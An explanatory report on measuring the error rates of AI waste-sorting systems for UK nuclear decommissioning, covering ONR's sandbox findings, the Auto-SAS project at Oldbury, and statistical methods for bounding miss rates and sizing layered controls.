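# Autonomous sorting systems: measuring reliability in early operation and reducing controls as evidence grows

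## Sorting systems, their controls and the period of early operation

An autonomous sorting system uses artificial intelligence (AI) to decide which route an item takes. Recycling plants run such systems on household waste, and the UK now plans to run one on radioactive waste, where sorting errors are far more serious. The system includes the trained model, the sensors, the robot, the checks that use no AI and the people who work the line. Nobody knows its error rate well when it first handles real items, because the dirt, damage and clutter of real waste rarely match what the developers had in the laboratory. Operators therefore begin with strict checks and may relax them as evidence builds up. The period of early operation runs from the first real item until operators know the system well enough to set lasting checks.

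A sorting system at a closed nuclear power station might handle scrap left in a vault from the years when the station generated power. A machine lifts out a short metal fitting and places it under a bank of sensors. The AI component, which is the trained model inside the system, assigns the fitting to one of the categories it learned from labelled examples. A robot arm then drops the fitting into one of two containers. One container goes to a store for intermediate-level waste. The other leaves the site as low-level waste, perhaps after a final radiation measurement and a signature.

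UK policy separates these two classes by radioactivity per tonne. Low-level waste (LLW) contains at most 4 gigabecquerels per tonne of alpha activity and 12 of beta and gamma activity (a gigabecquerel is a billion radioactive decays a second). Intermediate-level waste (ILW) exceeds either limit but does not give off enough heat to affect the design of its store. A camera does not measure radioactivity, so where the AI component works from images, it identifies what kind of object the fitting is, and the sorting depends on people having already worked out how radioactive objects of that kind tend to be.

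The AI component can pass an ILW fitting as LLW, which is a miss (false negative), or flag an LLW fitting as ILW, which is a false alarm (false positive). A false alarm mostly wastes money, because the fitting takes up shielded storage for decades alongside waste awaiting a deep disposal facility that the UK has yet to build. A miss is worse because, unless a later step stops it, the fitting arrives at a facility whose permit does not cover it, which is a misconsignment. Workers there may handle it with protection meant for less radioactive material, and someone then has to find and retrieve it.

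Designers can adjust how readily the AI component flags an item as intermediate-level waste (ILW). Flagging more items reduces missed ILW but increases false alarms. *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026), published by the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which regulates safety at UK nuclear sites, calls this setting the operating point. At the extreme, every item goes to the ILW store, so no ILW is missed but no money is saved. UK sites already treat mixed waste this way without AI. Sorting by hand is complex and hazardous, so they class the whole mixture as ILW or as plutonium contaminated material, according to the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority's *NDA launches pioneering robotics partnership to manage nuclear waste* (June 2025). The Authority (NDA), the public body that owns the UK's oldest nuclear sites, would like to stop paying ILW prices for low-level waste (LLW).

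### Controls and the legal tests behind them

A control is anything that prevents an error or catches it before it does harm. An engineered control does this with equipment, such as a radiation detector wired to a gate that stays shut when the reading is too high. It works the same way at any hour, as long as someone maintains and calibrates it.

A procedural control is a rule that people follow, such as having a second operator review the images of each item or holding every container before dispatch. Procedural controls are easy to introduce and change. However, they rely on people's attention, and ONR lists fatigue and lapses of attention among the difficulties of human oversight.

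A system fails safely if a fault leaves the item somewhere harmless. If a camera fails or the AI component cannot classify an object, a sorting line should stop the belt or send the item to the ILW container, never to the LLW container.

The safety case is the documented argument, supported by evidence, that an activity is safe enough. The dutyholder, the organisation legally responsible for the site, must make that argument and keep it true as the plant changes.

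In the UK, safety risks must be reduced to a level "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). This means a dutyholder must keep reducing a risk until the money, time or trouble needed for the next measure would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. The test allows a dutyholder to drop a control if they can show that it removes almost no risk and takes a great deal of money, time or trouble to keep.

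The environmental counterpart is "best available techniques" (BAT), which ONR defines as the latest stage of development, taking into account what has worked in comparable plants and what is economically feasible. BAT therefore changes as technology and knowledge change, so a method that qualified when a plant opened may not qualify later.

### ONR's sort-and-segregation use case

ONR ran a regulatory sandbox from September 2025 to March 2026. This was a set of workshops in which regulators and site operators worked through a proposed technology together, outside any formal decision. The Environment Agency and other regulators took part. The two use cases were the inspection of weld radiographs and waste characterisation. The waste case covered one tool that estimates how runny radioactive sludge is and another that separates ILW items from LLW. Its dutyholders were Sellafield Limited and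 Nuclear Restoration Services (NRS), which runs several closed nuclear sites.

The sandbox dealt only with what ONR calls narrow machine learning, in which people train a model on labelled examples for a single task and the model does no further learning in service. Its error rate is easier to measure because the model does not change, so earlier error counts stay relevant for as long as the waste and the sensors stay the same.

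Annex 4 of the report describes the sorting tool in only a few lines. Operators currently pick out specific waste items by eye, and gamma checks back them up. Under the proposed arrangement, an AI component would identify the items, and a separate gamma detector without AI would then verify the radioactivity of the items it identified. The manual process "achieves zero misconsignment errors", which ONR attributes to careful inspection combined with gamma checks. The aim is to keep errors at zero while identifying items faster. The AI component's detection performance is currently about 80%.

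ONR does not state what the 80% measures, and the possible meanings differ widely. Suppose the line handles 1,000 items and 50 of them are ILW (invented numbers). If 80% is the share of ILW items that the AI component finds, it finds 40 and misses 10. If 80% is the share of all items that it classifies correctly, it makes 200 errors, and anywhere from none to all 50 of the ILW items could be missed. If 80% is the share of flagged items that really are ILW, then 20% of flagged items are false alarms and the number of misses is unknown. Computer vision developers also use composite scores that depend partly on whether a model draws its box in the right place, and a score of 80% on one of those cannot be converted into any of the other three measures.

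It is odd that the sorting tool's target is only a percentage, because the other entries in the same annex are more precise. The target for weld inspection is a 90% probability of detecting an actionable defect, at 95% confidence. Even the sludge tool, whose training data did not yet exist, has a preliminary target of characterising two out of every three drops correctly. Of the three tools, only the sorting tool could put an item on the wrong route through its errors alone.

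The figure of zero misconsignments is also hard to interpret, because ONR does not give the number of items, the years covered or how a misconsignment would have been discovered. It would be impressive if someone had independently re-measured a hundred thousand items and found no errors, and close to no evidence if nobody checked items after dispatch. The manual process may well deserve its reputation, but the annex does not give enough information to judge.

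The bigger gap concerns the gamma detector, because "AI-identified items" can describe two different plants. In one, the detector measures only the items that the AI component flags as suspected ILW. This removes false alarms, but the 10 missed items from the example above stay in the LLW stream unmeasured, so a single mistake by the AI component is enough for a misconsignment. In the other plant, the detector measures everything on its way to the LLW container, including the 10 missed items, so a misconsignment occurs only if the AI component and the detector both fail on the same item.

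ONR describes the architecture as defence in depth, with independent levels of protection that would all have to fail before harm arises. That description fits the plant where the detector measures the whole LLW stream, but the phrase "AI-identified items" fits at least as well with the plant where the detector measures only the items the AI flags. This difference matters more than whether the AI component scores 80% or 90%. If a good detector measures the whole stream, a mediocre AI component is mainly an inconvenience, but if the detector measures only flagged items, a 20% miss rate would be far too high for a process that is meant to have no misconsignments.

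Even with a well-placed detector, a gamma reading is a poor guide to whether an item exceeds the alpha limit, because some alpha emitters, such as plutonium, give off only weak gamma rays. It is a much better guide for steel that has spent years in a reactor, where strong gamma emitters tend to dominate. Anyone relying on the detector therefore needs to know which kind of waste is in the vault.

### The finding on early operations

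The last finding in Annex 2 of the report describes how dutyholders might learn and use a system's error rates. ONR presents it as learning from the workshops, not as a formal regulatory position. It is still the clearest outline of the approach from a UK nuclear regulator, and it sets out the steps in order.

The period of early operation begins with active demonstrations, trials or the first phase of operation. Dutyholders can use these to gather evidence, provided that robust controls let the system fail safely. Stopping the belt when a camera fails is easy because the fault is obvious, but nothing looks wrong when the AI component confidently labels an ILW fitting as LLW. To fail safely in that case, the system needs another check, independent of the AI component, before the fitting is loaded onto the lorry.

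ONR says that operators "may be able to assess" the rates of false positives and false negatives during this phase. Its caution is fair, because false negatives are harder to count. False positives are all in the ILW pile, where a detector can identify them. False negatives are in the LLW pile among items that belong there, so operators can count them only by establishing the true class of items that the AI component has already passed. If a plant's detector measures only flagged items, the trial will produce a thorough record of false positives but no estimate of the false negative rate.

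The measured rates then help determine which engineered and procedural controls are proportionate for full operation. ONR names misconsignment as the risk. A line with many false alarms and hardly any misses might need a quick way to re-measure flagged items, while a line with many misses and few false alarms needs a stronger barrier before dispatch.

ONR considers it generally prudent to adopt more stringent controls when there is significant initial uncertainty about the AI component. The main text of the report makes the same point about new technology in general, for which extra preventive or protective measures may be appropriate during commissioning and initial operation, until the dutyholder understands the risks. ONR expects the dutyholder to manage the uncertainty while keeping the risk tolerable and ALARP throughout.

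As operators learn more, they may safely reduce or remove some controls, but the burden is on them to show that these are "unnecessarily onerous". A year without reported misconsignments is not enough evidence, because it could mean either that the control was unnecessary or that it was catching the errors. To tell which, the operator needs to know how many misses the control caught, which requires recording them from the first day.

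Finally, ONR advises dutyholders to consider from the outset whether they can design the system or the building with enough flexibility for later adjustment. It gives no examples, but these could include a detector that can measure every item or one in ten, a loop that returns items for a second check, and spare floor space for another instrument. A nuclear facility is expensive to alter once it has become radioactive, so an operator who learns in the third year that a review station is unnecessary, or that one is missing, may be unable to make the change cheaply. ONR discusses only reductions at this point, but a plant should also be able to tighten a control after relaxing it.

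The finding does not specify the error rate at which a control may be removed, how many items would count as enough learning, or who makes the decision.

### Auto-SAS at Oldbury

Auto-SAS, short for autonomous sorting and segregation, is the UK programme that will have to supply such numbers. It follows a competition in which companies tried to show that machines could sort mixed nuclear waste at all. In its July 2024 tender notice, *Automated Sort and Segregate (Auto-SAS)*, the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority (2024) explained why the job is difficult. Ideally workers would handle waste once and separate it where it arises, but safety measures and shortages of time, space and staff often make accurate separation on the spot impossible. The notice's stated goal is a large-scale active demonstration (one using radioactive material) at technology readiness level 6. On the usual nine-step scale,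 that means a working prototype in realistic conditions, three steps short of routine use.

The NDA has committed up to £9.5 million over four years. The tender split this into up to £5.5 million for development off site and up to £4 million for deployment on site. ARCTEC, a joint venture of the engineering firms AtkinsRéalis and Createc, won the development contract for just under £5 million. The contract ends on 31 July 2027, according to the award notice on Contracts Finder (2025). NRS leads the project and will host the machine at Oldbury, a closed nuclear power station in South Gloucestershire, where it is to separate LLW from ILW in waste retrieved from the site's vaults. Sellafield is a partner because it may want the next machine, and Nuclear Waste Services, the NDA's disposal arm, advises on where the waste can go.

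The purpose is to spare workers a hazardous job and to save money. At the launch, the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority (NDA) spoke of saving hundreds of millions of pounds in storage and disposal costs. At a research seminar in March 2026, it put the figure at more than £400 million. ONR repeats that figure with the proviso that somebody develops the technology and applies it to the wide range of mixed wastes across the NDA's sites, so it is not a forecast for Oldbury. Neither publication shows the calculation. All of the saving on disposal depends on the system classifying items as LLW, which is also the only classification that can produce a miss. The present practice of sending a site's whole mixture to the ILW store is wasteful, but it avoids the risk of misconsigning ILW to an LLW facility, which Auto-SAS would introduce. ONR's use case has a different baseline, a manual process that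 already separates the items.

That difference is one reason not to treat the 80% in ONR's annex as a score for Auto-SAS. Another is that ONR does not tie the percentage to any particular machine or site, although the annex and Auto-SAS have organisations in common and the annex quotes the NDA's savings estimate.

Accounts of the programme's progress in 2026 conflict. Government Technology's *Robotics trialled to tackle nuclear waste* reports that two trials, including Auto-SAS, are "currently taking place" at Oldbury, and Nuclear Restoration Services' *latest news* (2026) dates its own story about the robotics trials there to 30 June. Tomorrow's World Today's *Robots Will be Deployed to Help Clean Decommissioned Nuclear Plants* says that testing of Auto-SAS will begin around mid-2027. This source is weaker, but its date fits much better with the NDA's timetable, in which the first phase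 runs until August 2027 and delivers a complete system in an inactive environment, with no radioactive waste. The trial under way at Oldbury in the summer of 2026 was most likely the other project, in which an operator remotely controls a robot arm to handle debris from fuel elements. Operators there now do that work in full protective gear, reaching over thick shielding walls with long gripping tools.

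If the project is on schedule, Auto-SAS has not yet sorted any radioactive items, and its error rate on real waste is unknown. The tender requires ARCTEC's machine to pass a factory acceptance test before it leaves for Oldbury and a site acceptance test after it arrives. The operators must then run it for a number of cycles within a fixed period, until they have met the objectives of a learning plan. The Nuclear Decommissioning Authority's notice does not give the number of cycles, which will largely determine how small an error rate the demonstration can establish.

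## Measuring the error rate of a sorting system

The number of cycles the Oldbury demonstration needs depends on how small an error rate its operators want to establish and how rare the hazardous items are. Suppose a line sorts 10,000 items, of which 500 are ILW and 9,500 are LLW, and its AI component misses 25 of the ILW items and raises 190 false alarms.

| True class | Flagged as ILW | Accepted as LLW | Total |
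|---|---|---|---|
| ILW | 475 | 25 | 500 |
| LLW | 190 | 9,310 | 9,500 |

The miss rate is 25 out of 500, or 5%, and the false alarm rate is 190 out of 9,500, or 2%. Stream contamination, the share of the accepted stream that is ILW, is 25 out of 9,335, or 0.27%. The same 25 items can look like a serious problem or a negligible one, depending on whether the operator divides them by all ILW items or by all accepted items. Overall accuracy is the least useful figure, because it is almost 98% here but would still be 95% for a component that accepted every item as LLW.

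Operators also need to decide what to count before the first item arrives. The AI component can label a fitting correctly, but the robot can still drop it into the wrong container. A gamma detector can also stop a fitting that the AI component missed. To tell these cases apart, operators have to record the AI component's label, the final route and the ground truth separately for each item. They also need a rule for counting items that the AI component cannot classify. Leaving those out excludes the hardest items and makes the miss rate look lower than it is.

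### Why misses are harder to count than false alarms

Checking only the items a detector flags reveals none of the 25 misses. Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. This happens when doctors send patients who test positive for a definitive examination and send most of the others home, so nobody learns how many of the others were ill.

Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an invented example. Of 500 patients, 100 have an abnormal scan, and 75 of those have a biopsy, which finds disease in 50. Only 40 of the 400 patients with a normal scan have a biopsy, which finds disease in 5. Among patients who had a biopsy, the scan detected 50 of 55 cases, or 91%. But if disease is equally common in the patients who had no biopsy, within each scan group, there are about 67 cases among the 100 patients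 with abnormal scans and 50 among the 400 with normal scans. The scan then detected only about 67 of 117 cases, or 57%.

The correction is simple, but chance can change its result a lot. In the same example, finding one ill patient instead of two among those 40 biopsies raises the corrected detection rate from 77% to 87%, and finding none raises it to 100%. Cronin and Vickers found the same problem in published studies. One study of a cervical cancer test reported 100% detection after correction, and a single extra false negative would have cut that to 70%. A study of heart scans that had found 32 false negatives was much steadier, since finding 25 or 40 would have moved its detection rate only from 65% to 68% or 62%. This is a problem for good sorting systems, because the fewer misses a system makes, the fewer its operators will find and the less reliable any correction becomes.

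People who evaluate tests for a living regularly overlook the bias. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 112 studies in major medical journals that found the bias in 54% of them.

The problem remains if both groups are checked but the checks differ in quality. A site might send flagged items for laboratory analysis and give accepted items a quick gamma reading. According to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, using a better reference test for the positives makes both the detection rate and the false alarm rate look better than they are, but *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* concludes that the error can go either way. A quick check that overlooks ILW among the accepted items will make the miss rate look too low.

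No statistical method can make up for leaving the accepted items unchecked. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) prove this in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, and their argument applies directly to waste. Suppose two vaults have identical flagged items, but every accepted item is LLW in one vault and ILW in the other. An operator who measures only flagged items collects the same data from both, so any calculation gives the same answer for both. To be safe for the second vault, that answer has to allow for the possibility that the whole accepted stream is ILW.

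This applies to the plant in ONR's annex if its gamma detector measures only AI-identified items. The problem is somewhat less severe for the weld-inspection tool in the same annex, since a radiographer would periodically review some of the radiographs that the AI component had cleared. How much this review reveals about missed defects depends on how many radiographs it covers and how they are chosen.

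### Imperfect ground truth

Measuring the accepted items helps only if the measurement is accurate. On most lines the practical measurement is a gamma reading, which shielding can make too low. About two centimetres of steel halve the gamma rays from cobalt-60, a common strong emitter in steel from reactors, so a thick casing can make a very active item seem only mildly active. Even thin steel can substantially lower the reading from plutonium. Much of that reading comes from americium, which builds up in plutonium over time, and less than a millimetre of steel halves americium's main gamma ray.

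Neutron counting or laboratory analysis can give better measurements, but both are too slow and expensive to use on every item, so sites often measure one easily detected substance and infer the amounts of the others from ratios established earlier for that kind of waste. If the ratio is wrong for a particular item, the operator's "ground truth" is wrong too, and repeating the reading will not reveal the error.

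Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari provide a correction for a check that misses some hazardous items. If the check recognises at least 80% of them, the operator divides the upper bound on contamination by 0.8, so a bound of 1% becomes 1.25%. False alarms only make the bound more conservative. The check must recognise at least 80% of every kind of hazardous item, not just 80% on average. A detector that recognises nearly all bare steel but no lead-lined sources might well average 80%, but its recognition rate for lead-lined sources is zero, so the correction would mean dividing by zero and cannot give a bound that covers them.

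Where no better method exists, *The American Society for Microbiology collaboration with the CDC* recommends reporting "agreement" with the existing test instead of sensitivity, the medical name for the detection rate. Similarly, a trial that compares the AI component only with an operator's visual inspection measures how often the two agree. That agreement could include cases where both mistake a shielded ILW item for scrap.

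### What a run without misses proves

Suppose the operators do have reliable ground truth for a number of ILW items, n, and the AI component flagged every one. A component with a true miss rate of p would manage this with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that probability falls to 5%, because any worse component would have had less than a one in twenty chance of such a clean run. Solving for p gives

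p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n),

which is roughly 3/n. Surgeons use the same rule. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend it to doctors who read that an operation has had no complications so far. Zero complications in 100 patients is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.

When the sample contains misses, the operator can use the Clopper-Pearson bound, published in 1934. It is the highest miss rate at which the chance of seeing that many misses or fewer is still at least 5%. For example, 5 misses among 500 ILW items give an observed miss rate of 1% and an upper bound of about 2.1%. Statisticians call the method exact because the chance that the bound falls below the true miss rate never exceeds 5%, even in small samples. This guarantee often makes the bound a little higher than necessary.

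ONR's target for weld radiographs is a bound of this kind. It is a 90% probability of detection at 95% confidence, which ONR describes as the current industry standard, so the 95% upper bound on the miss rate must be at most 10%. An AI component meets the target if it detects 29 defects out of 29, because a component with a 10% miss rate would do so with a probability of only 4.7% (0.9^29). If it misses one defect, it needs to detect 45 out of 46.

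A test that requires detecting all 29 defects is hard to pass, despite its small size. A component that detects 95% of defects has only a 23% chance of passing, and one that detects 99% has a 75% chance. If the sorting tool's 80% is the share of ILW items it finds, its chance of passing is about 1 in 650. Yet passing would prove rather little for waste sorting, where a 10% miss rate would put 50 of the example line's 500 ILW items into the LLW stream.

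The weld test also doesn't measure false alarms, because a component that flagged every image would get 29 out of 29. ONR notes that the developers train and test their models only on images of defects. That is fine for counting misses, but they will need images of sound welds to learn how often the tool flags one by mistake.

For the example line, where one item in twenty is ILW, the sample sizes grow quickly as the target becomes stricter.

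| Miss rate to rule out, at 95% confidence | ILW items needed if none is missed | Items sorted to obtain them | ILW items needed if one is missed | Items sorted to obtain them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 580 | 46 | 920 |
| 1% | 299 | 5,980 | 473 | 9,460 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 59,900 | 4,742 | 94,840 |

To know that the run of 5,980 items contained 299 ILW items and that the AI component missed none of them, the operators need ground truth for the accepted items as well as the flagged ones. In effect, they have to measure all the items, which is more work than sorting them.

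Some statisticians object to relying on upper bounds at all. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that a bound meant to be cautious can backfire when used in a later calculation, and that it is better to combine the data with whatever else is known. Suppose two machines have missed nothing, one in 299 ILW items and the other in 2,995. Their bounds differ by a factor of ten, so a manager who compares bounds will choose the machine with the longer trial, even if the other is better. The bound also exaggerates the likely number of misses. After 299 clean results, the 1% bound corresponds to five misses in the next 500 ILW items, but a Bayesian who began by treating every miss rate as equally likely would expect fewer than two.

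That is a good reason to leave the bound out of a cost forecast, but a weaker reason to leave it out of a safety case during early operation, because the other knowledge available then comes largely from the supplier's laboratory. The trial is meant to test whether those results hold on real waste.

### A clean sample of the LLW stream

Measuring thousands of items is expensive, so an operator will be tempted to sample a few hundred at random from the LLW stream instead. If 300 sampled items contain no ILW, the formula gives an upper bound on stream contamination of just under 1%, which seems very good.

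However, the LLW stream holds about 9,600 items, and 1% of those is about 96. If those 96 were all ILW, the AI component would have missed 96 of the 500 ILW items, a miss rate of 19%. A single ILW item in the sample would raise the bound to about 150 missed items and the miss rate to 30%. The sample is sound evidence about the LLW stream, which may be what the facility receiving the waste cares about, but it is weak evidence about how well the AI component finds ILW, because ILW was rare to begin with.

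Lawyers have long used this test on documents. In a lawsuit, one side may have to hand over every relevant document in a huge collection, and software helps decide which ones people read. Reviewers then sample the unread documents to estimate how many relevant ones were missed. Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021), in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*, define elusion as the number of missed relevant documents divided by the number of unread documents, which is the same measure as stream contamination.

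Legal experience offers a warning about sample sizes. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes an "odd fixation" on samples of 2,399 documents, which give a margin of error of 2 percentage points at 95% confidence. On the example line, 2% contamination would mean 194 missed items, or 39% of the ILW. But a sample of that size with no missed items limits contamination to about 0.125%, or 12 missed items, so the 2-point margin tells the operator very little about the miss rate. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) criticizes vendors and pundits for quoting margins of error in a way that makes their estimates of recall, the share of relevant documents found, seem more precise than they are.

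On a real line, the operator doesn't know that there are 500 ILW items, so that total has to be estimated too. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari do this by checking both the flagged and the accepted items. Suppose the operator measures every flagged item and confirms 480 as ILW, then samples 300 accepted items and finds no ILW. The accepted stream could still contain about 95 more ILW items, so the miss rate is at most 95 out of 575, or about 17%.

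To show that no more than 5 of the 500 ILW items got through, the operator would need to inspect a sample of about 3,700 of the 9,500 accepted items and find no ILW in it, according to the same paper's formula. The paper also proves a limit on how far a better way of choosing items can reduce the number inspected. Any audit that passes a bad stream at most 5% of the time and a perfectly clean one at least 95% of the time must inspect at least about 1,400 accepted items on average when the stream is clean, however it picks the next item. An operator could inspect fewer only by assuming something about where the misses are, and would then have to defend that assumption in the safety case.

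### Seeded items and better sampling

Operators can add rare items to the feed instead of waiting for them to appear. These seeded items are test pieces whose class the operators already know, such as a fitting from the vault that a laboratory has analysed or a dummy containing a sealed radioactive source. Operators put each one into the feed, record whether the AI component flags it and remove it before dispatch. If the component flags 299 seeded ILW items without a miss, operators can rule out a miss rate above 1% for items like the seeded ones without first sorting 5,980 items.

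The result holds only for items like the seeds, and a clean, intact fitting is easier to recognise than one that has spent forty years under sludge. Operators should also not collect seeds only from items that the AI component has flagged, since it can already recognise those. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari make the same point about documents, where relevant items taken only from the selected pile are not a fair sample of all relevant items. If people also check the line, they must not know which items are seeds, or the test will measure them when they are being more careful than usual.

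An operator with a limited stock of test items can get more out of it by varying the items. The same paper describes a stress test in which the tester creates variants of each relevant item by a method fixed in advance and counts how often the system misses one. For waste, the operator could bend a fitting, coat it in dust or half bury it under other scrap. The result covers only the kinds of change the operator chose, so a test with dust gives no assurance about fittings cut in half. Variants of one fitting are also not independent, so 300 images showing ten views of each of 30 fittings do not count as 300 independent test items.

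Operators can divide the accepted stream into groups, or strata, and sample some more heavily, such as the items on which the AI component was least certain. This risk-weighted sampling finds more misses per measurement if the operator is right about where misses are most likely. But it can be worse for proving that there are few misses. Suppose the operator measures the 500 most doubtful accepted items and 300 of the remaining 9,000, and finds no ILW. The 9,000 could still contain about 90 missed items. If the operator had instead chosen all 800 items at random from the whole stream and found no ILW, the stream could contain only about 36. It therefore makes sense to keep some purely random checks even when risk-weighted ones look like a better use of the detector.

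Whatever the sampling scheme, the operator must record how each item was selected. The correction that Cronin and Vickers studied assumes that a patient's chance of being examined depended only on the test result. If a worker pulls out accepted items because they "look odd" and nobody records this, the operator cannot correct for it when calculating the error rate.

Separate miss rates for each type of item can reveal problems that an overall rate hides. Suppose the 500 ILW items include 20 sealed sources, and the AI component misses five items, all of them sealed sources. Its overall miss rate is 1%, but its miss rate for sealed sources is 25%. There is also less evidence about rare types. Even if the AI component flagged all 20 sources, the upper bound on its miss rate for them would be 14%.

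Reporting miss rates for many types at once requires more items, because each extra bound is another chance to be wrong. To show a miss rate below 1% for each of ten types, with 95% confidence that all ten claims hold, operators need 528 items of each type and no misses. That is 5,280 ILW items in total, which means sorting more than 100,000 items on the example line even if the types are equally common. A trial of a first machine is unlikely to sort that many. Seeding a few hundred examples of the types that would do most harm if missed seems better than trying to show the same miss rate for every type.

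### Clustered waste and other broken assumptions

All of these bounds treat each ILW item as an independent draw from the waste the system will later handle, but items retrieved together are often related. Workers filled the vaults over decades, often with a batch of similar scrap from one job, so a machine that lifts waste from one corner will bring up many items with the same shape, dirt and history. The AI component will probably recognise the rest of these items if it recognises one, and may well miss them all if it misses one.

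If the 299 ILW items in a trial with no misses came from ten skips, and items from the same skip always succeeded or failed together, the trial would amount to ten independent results. The upper bound on the miss rate would then be 26% instead of 1%. The real effect should be smaller, but by the usual survey formula, a correlation of just 0.1 between items in the same skip reduces the 299 items to the equivalent of about 77, which gives a bound of nearly 4%. Operators can limit this problem by spreading checks over many skips and vault areas, and by reporting how many skips they sampled as well as how many items.

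Taking a larger sample does not make it representative. A project team has good reasons to start with the easiest vault, but 3,000 items from it may be a poor guide to the error rate in a vault filled in a different decade. Even a representative sample reflects only the waste and sensors at the time it was taken, so the error rate can change afterwards.

The AI component also has to stay the same while operators measure it. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari insist that whoever runs the audit must fix the selection rule before looking at the results. If engineers retrain the model to avoid the misses from a trial, they may well improve it, but they need fresh items to certify the new version. The same applies if they change the operating point after seeing which setting would have caught every item. An operator who recalculates after every batch and stops at the first good result will also tend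 to overstate performance.

For Auto-SAS, the retrieval plan therefore matters as much as the number of cycles. Twenty cycles on material from one part of a vault could produce a long record of correct results but leave the miss rate for the next part almost unknown.

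## Turning measured error rates into controls

To choose controls, an operator first has to convert the miss rate into a number of ILW items that will end up on the LLW route. The calculation multiplies three figures:

expected misconsignments = ILW items presented × the AI component's miss rate × the share of its misses that all later controls also let through.

The example line sorts 10,000 items, of which 500 are ILW. Suppose now that its AI component misses 20% of the ILW items, which is consistent with ONR's figure of about 80% if that figure is the share of ILW items found. It then accepts 100 ILW items as LLW, and only the gamma detector can stop them. ONR gives no performance figure for its detector, so every detector figure below is an assumption.

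If the detector measures only flagged items, all 100 ILW items that the AI component missed reach the LLW route. The number rises to 120 if operators let a low gamma reading overrule the AI component, because a detector that catches 95% of ILW will wrongly clear 20 of the 400 ILW items that the AI component flagged correctly. Operators may be tempted to allow this because it returns LLW items flagged by mistake to the cheaper route. Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, describe the same weakness in medicine, where doctors may give a second test only to patients who tested positive on the first.

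If the detector measures every item, and an alarm from either device sends the item to the ILW store, the detector catches 95 of the 100 misses and 5 get through. This requires 10,000 readings instead of 590.

Five is a large improvement, but the aim in ONR's use case is zero. A 95% chance of no misconsignments in 10,000 items requires an expected number of about 0.05, a hundredth of five. To achieve this, the controls after the AI component could let through only one in 2,000 of its misses. Retraining might halve the miss rate, but other controls would have to provide the rest of the improvement. NCC Group's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), commissioned by ONR, likewise concludes that operators are very unlikely to gain enough confidence in an AI component itself and will have to justify the wider system.

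Analysts at process plants do a similar calculation called layer of protection analysis. They estimate how often an accident would start, reduce that figure for each protective layer and compare the result with a target frequency. HSL (2016), the laboratory of Britain's workplace safety regulator, describes this comparison as the purpose of the method. If the estimated frequency is above the target, the plant needs another layer or a better one.

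During early operation, the operator should use the upper bound from the trial as the miss rate in this calculation, not the observed rate. If the 20% came from 10 misses among 50 ILW items, the 95% upper bound is about 32%. The operator should then plan for 160 misses, 8 of which would get past the detector and be misconsigned. ONR's consultation draft *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026) calls for this kind of caution where a safety case relies on uncertain figures.

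The consequences of sorting errors matter as much as their number. Five missorted steel fittings slightly over the activity limit might mean some paperwork and a return journey, while one missorted strong sealed source could give a worker a serious radiation dose. An operator therefore needs to count errors separately for each kind of item before comparing the cost of a control with the harm it prevents.

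On the example line, the detector has to measure 9,410 accepted items to stop 95 misconsignments, or about 100 readings for each. If a reading costs £20 and correcting a misconsignment costs £200,000 (both invented figures), preventing one costs about £2,000, which is easy to justify. A second pass through the detector would cost about £39,000 for each remaining ILW item it found. That still looks worthwhile, but the calculation assumes that the detector will catch 95% of the items it missed on the first pass.

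### Barriers that fail together

The detector probably missed those items for a reason that will still apply on the second pass and may also have misled the AI component. Suppose half of the component's 100 misses are shielded items, such as active scrap inside a closed steel box. The camera records only the box, and the steel absorbs much of the gamma radiation. If the detector catches 60% of the shielded items and 95% of the others, it misses 20 of the 50 shielded items and two or three of the other 50. The line then misconsigns 22 or 23 items, more than four times as many as before.

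An ordinary acceptance test could easily hide this. If those 50 are the only shielded ILW items on the line, the detector catches 91.5% of all 500 ILW items, which looks respectable. An operator who multiplied the two miss rates would expect eight or nine misconsignments. The correct formula has an extra term, which vets use when they combine tests for a gut infection in sheep, as in *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*:

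share missed by both = (AI miss rate × detector miss rate) + covariance.

The covariance is how much more often both devices miss the same item than they would if their misses were independent. Here it is 0.028, so they both miss 0.2 × 0.085 + 0.028 = 0.045 of the ILW items, or 22.5 of the 500.

When two tests tend to agree, the second is less sensitive to the cases that the first has missed, according to *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis*. On the example line, the detector catches 91.5% of all ILW but only 77.5% of the ILW the AI component misses. The operator needs the 77.5% figure but is unlikely to find it in a data sheet. *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* notes that manufacturers of medical tests typically don't report how their tests depend on others, which is one reason researchers so often assume independence. A sorting plant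 can measure the dependence by running seeded shielded items past both devices.

Fanshawe and colleagues show how far the assumption of independent errors can mislead. They analysed a stool test for bowel cancer that 1,309 patients with symptoms had taken twice. The first test found 9 of the 10 cancers. If errors were independent, two tests together should have found 99%, but they found only 90% because the second test missed the same cancer as the first. One patient is weak evidence, but the false alarms are far more convincing. Of the 1,299 patients without cancer, 63 tested positive both times, when independent errors would have produced about 11.

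Repeating the same test is an extreme case, and a camera and a gamma detector have much less in common. *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis* notes that tests built on similar principles tend to give the same wrong results more often. A gamma detector is therefore better to pair with a camera than a second camera, though this does not make the two independent.

Even without measuring the dependence between errors, an operator can calculate an upper limit on the number of items both the AI component and the detector miss. A detector that catches 95% of all 500 ILW items misses 25, so the two cannot both miss more than 25. The true number could be anywhere from 0 to 25, and the figure of 5 is correct only if the errors are independent. Fanshawe and colleagues recommend checking results across the whole range. Until someone measures the overlap, 25 seems the right number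 for a safety case.

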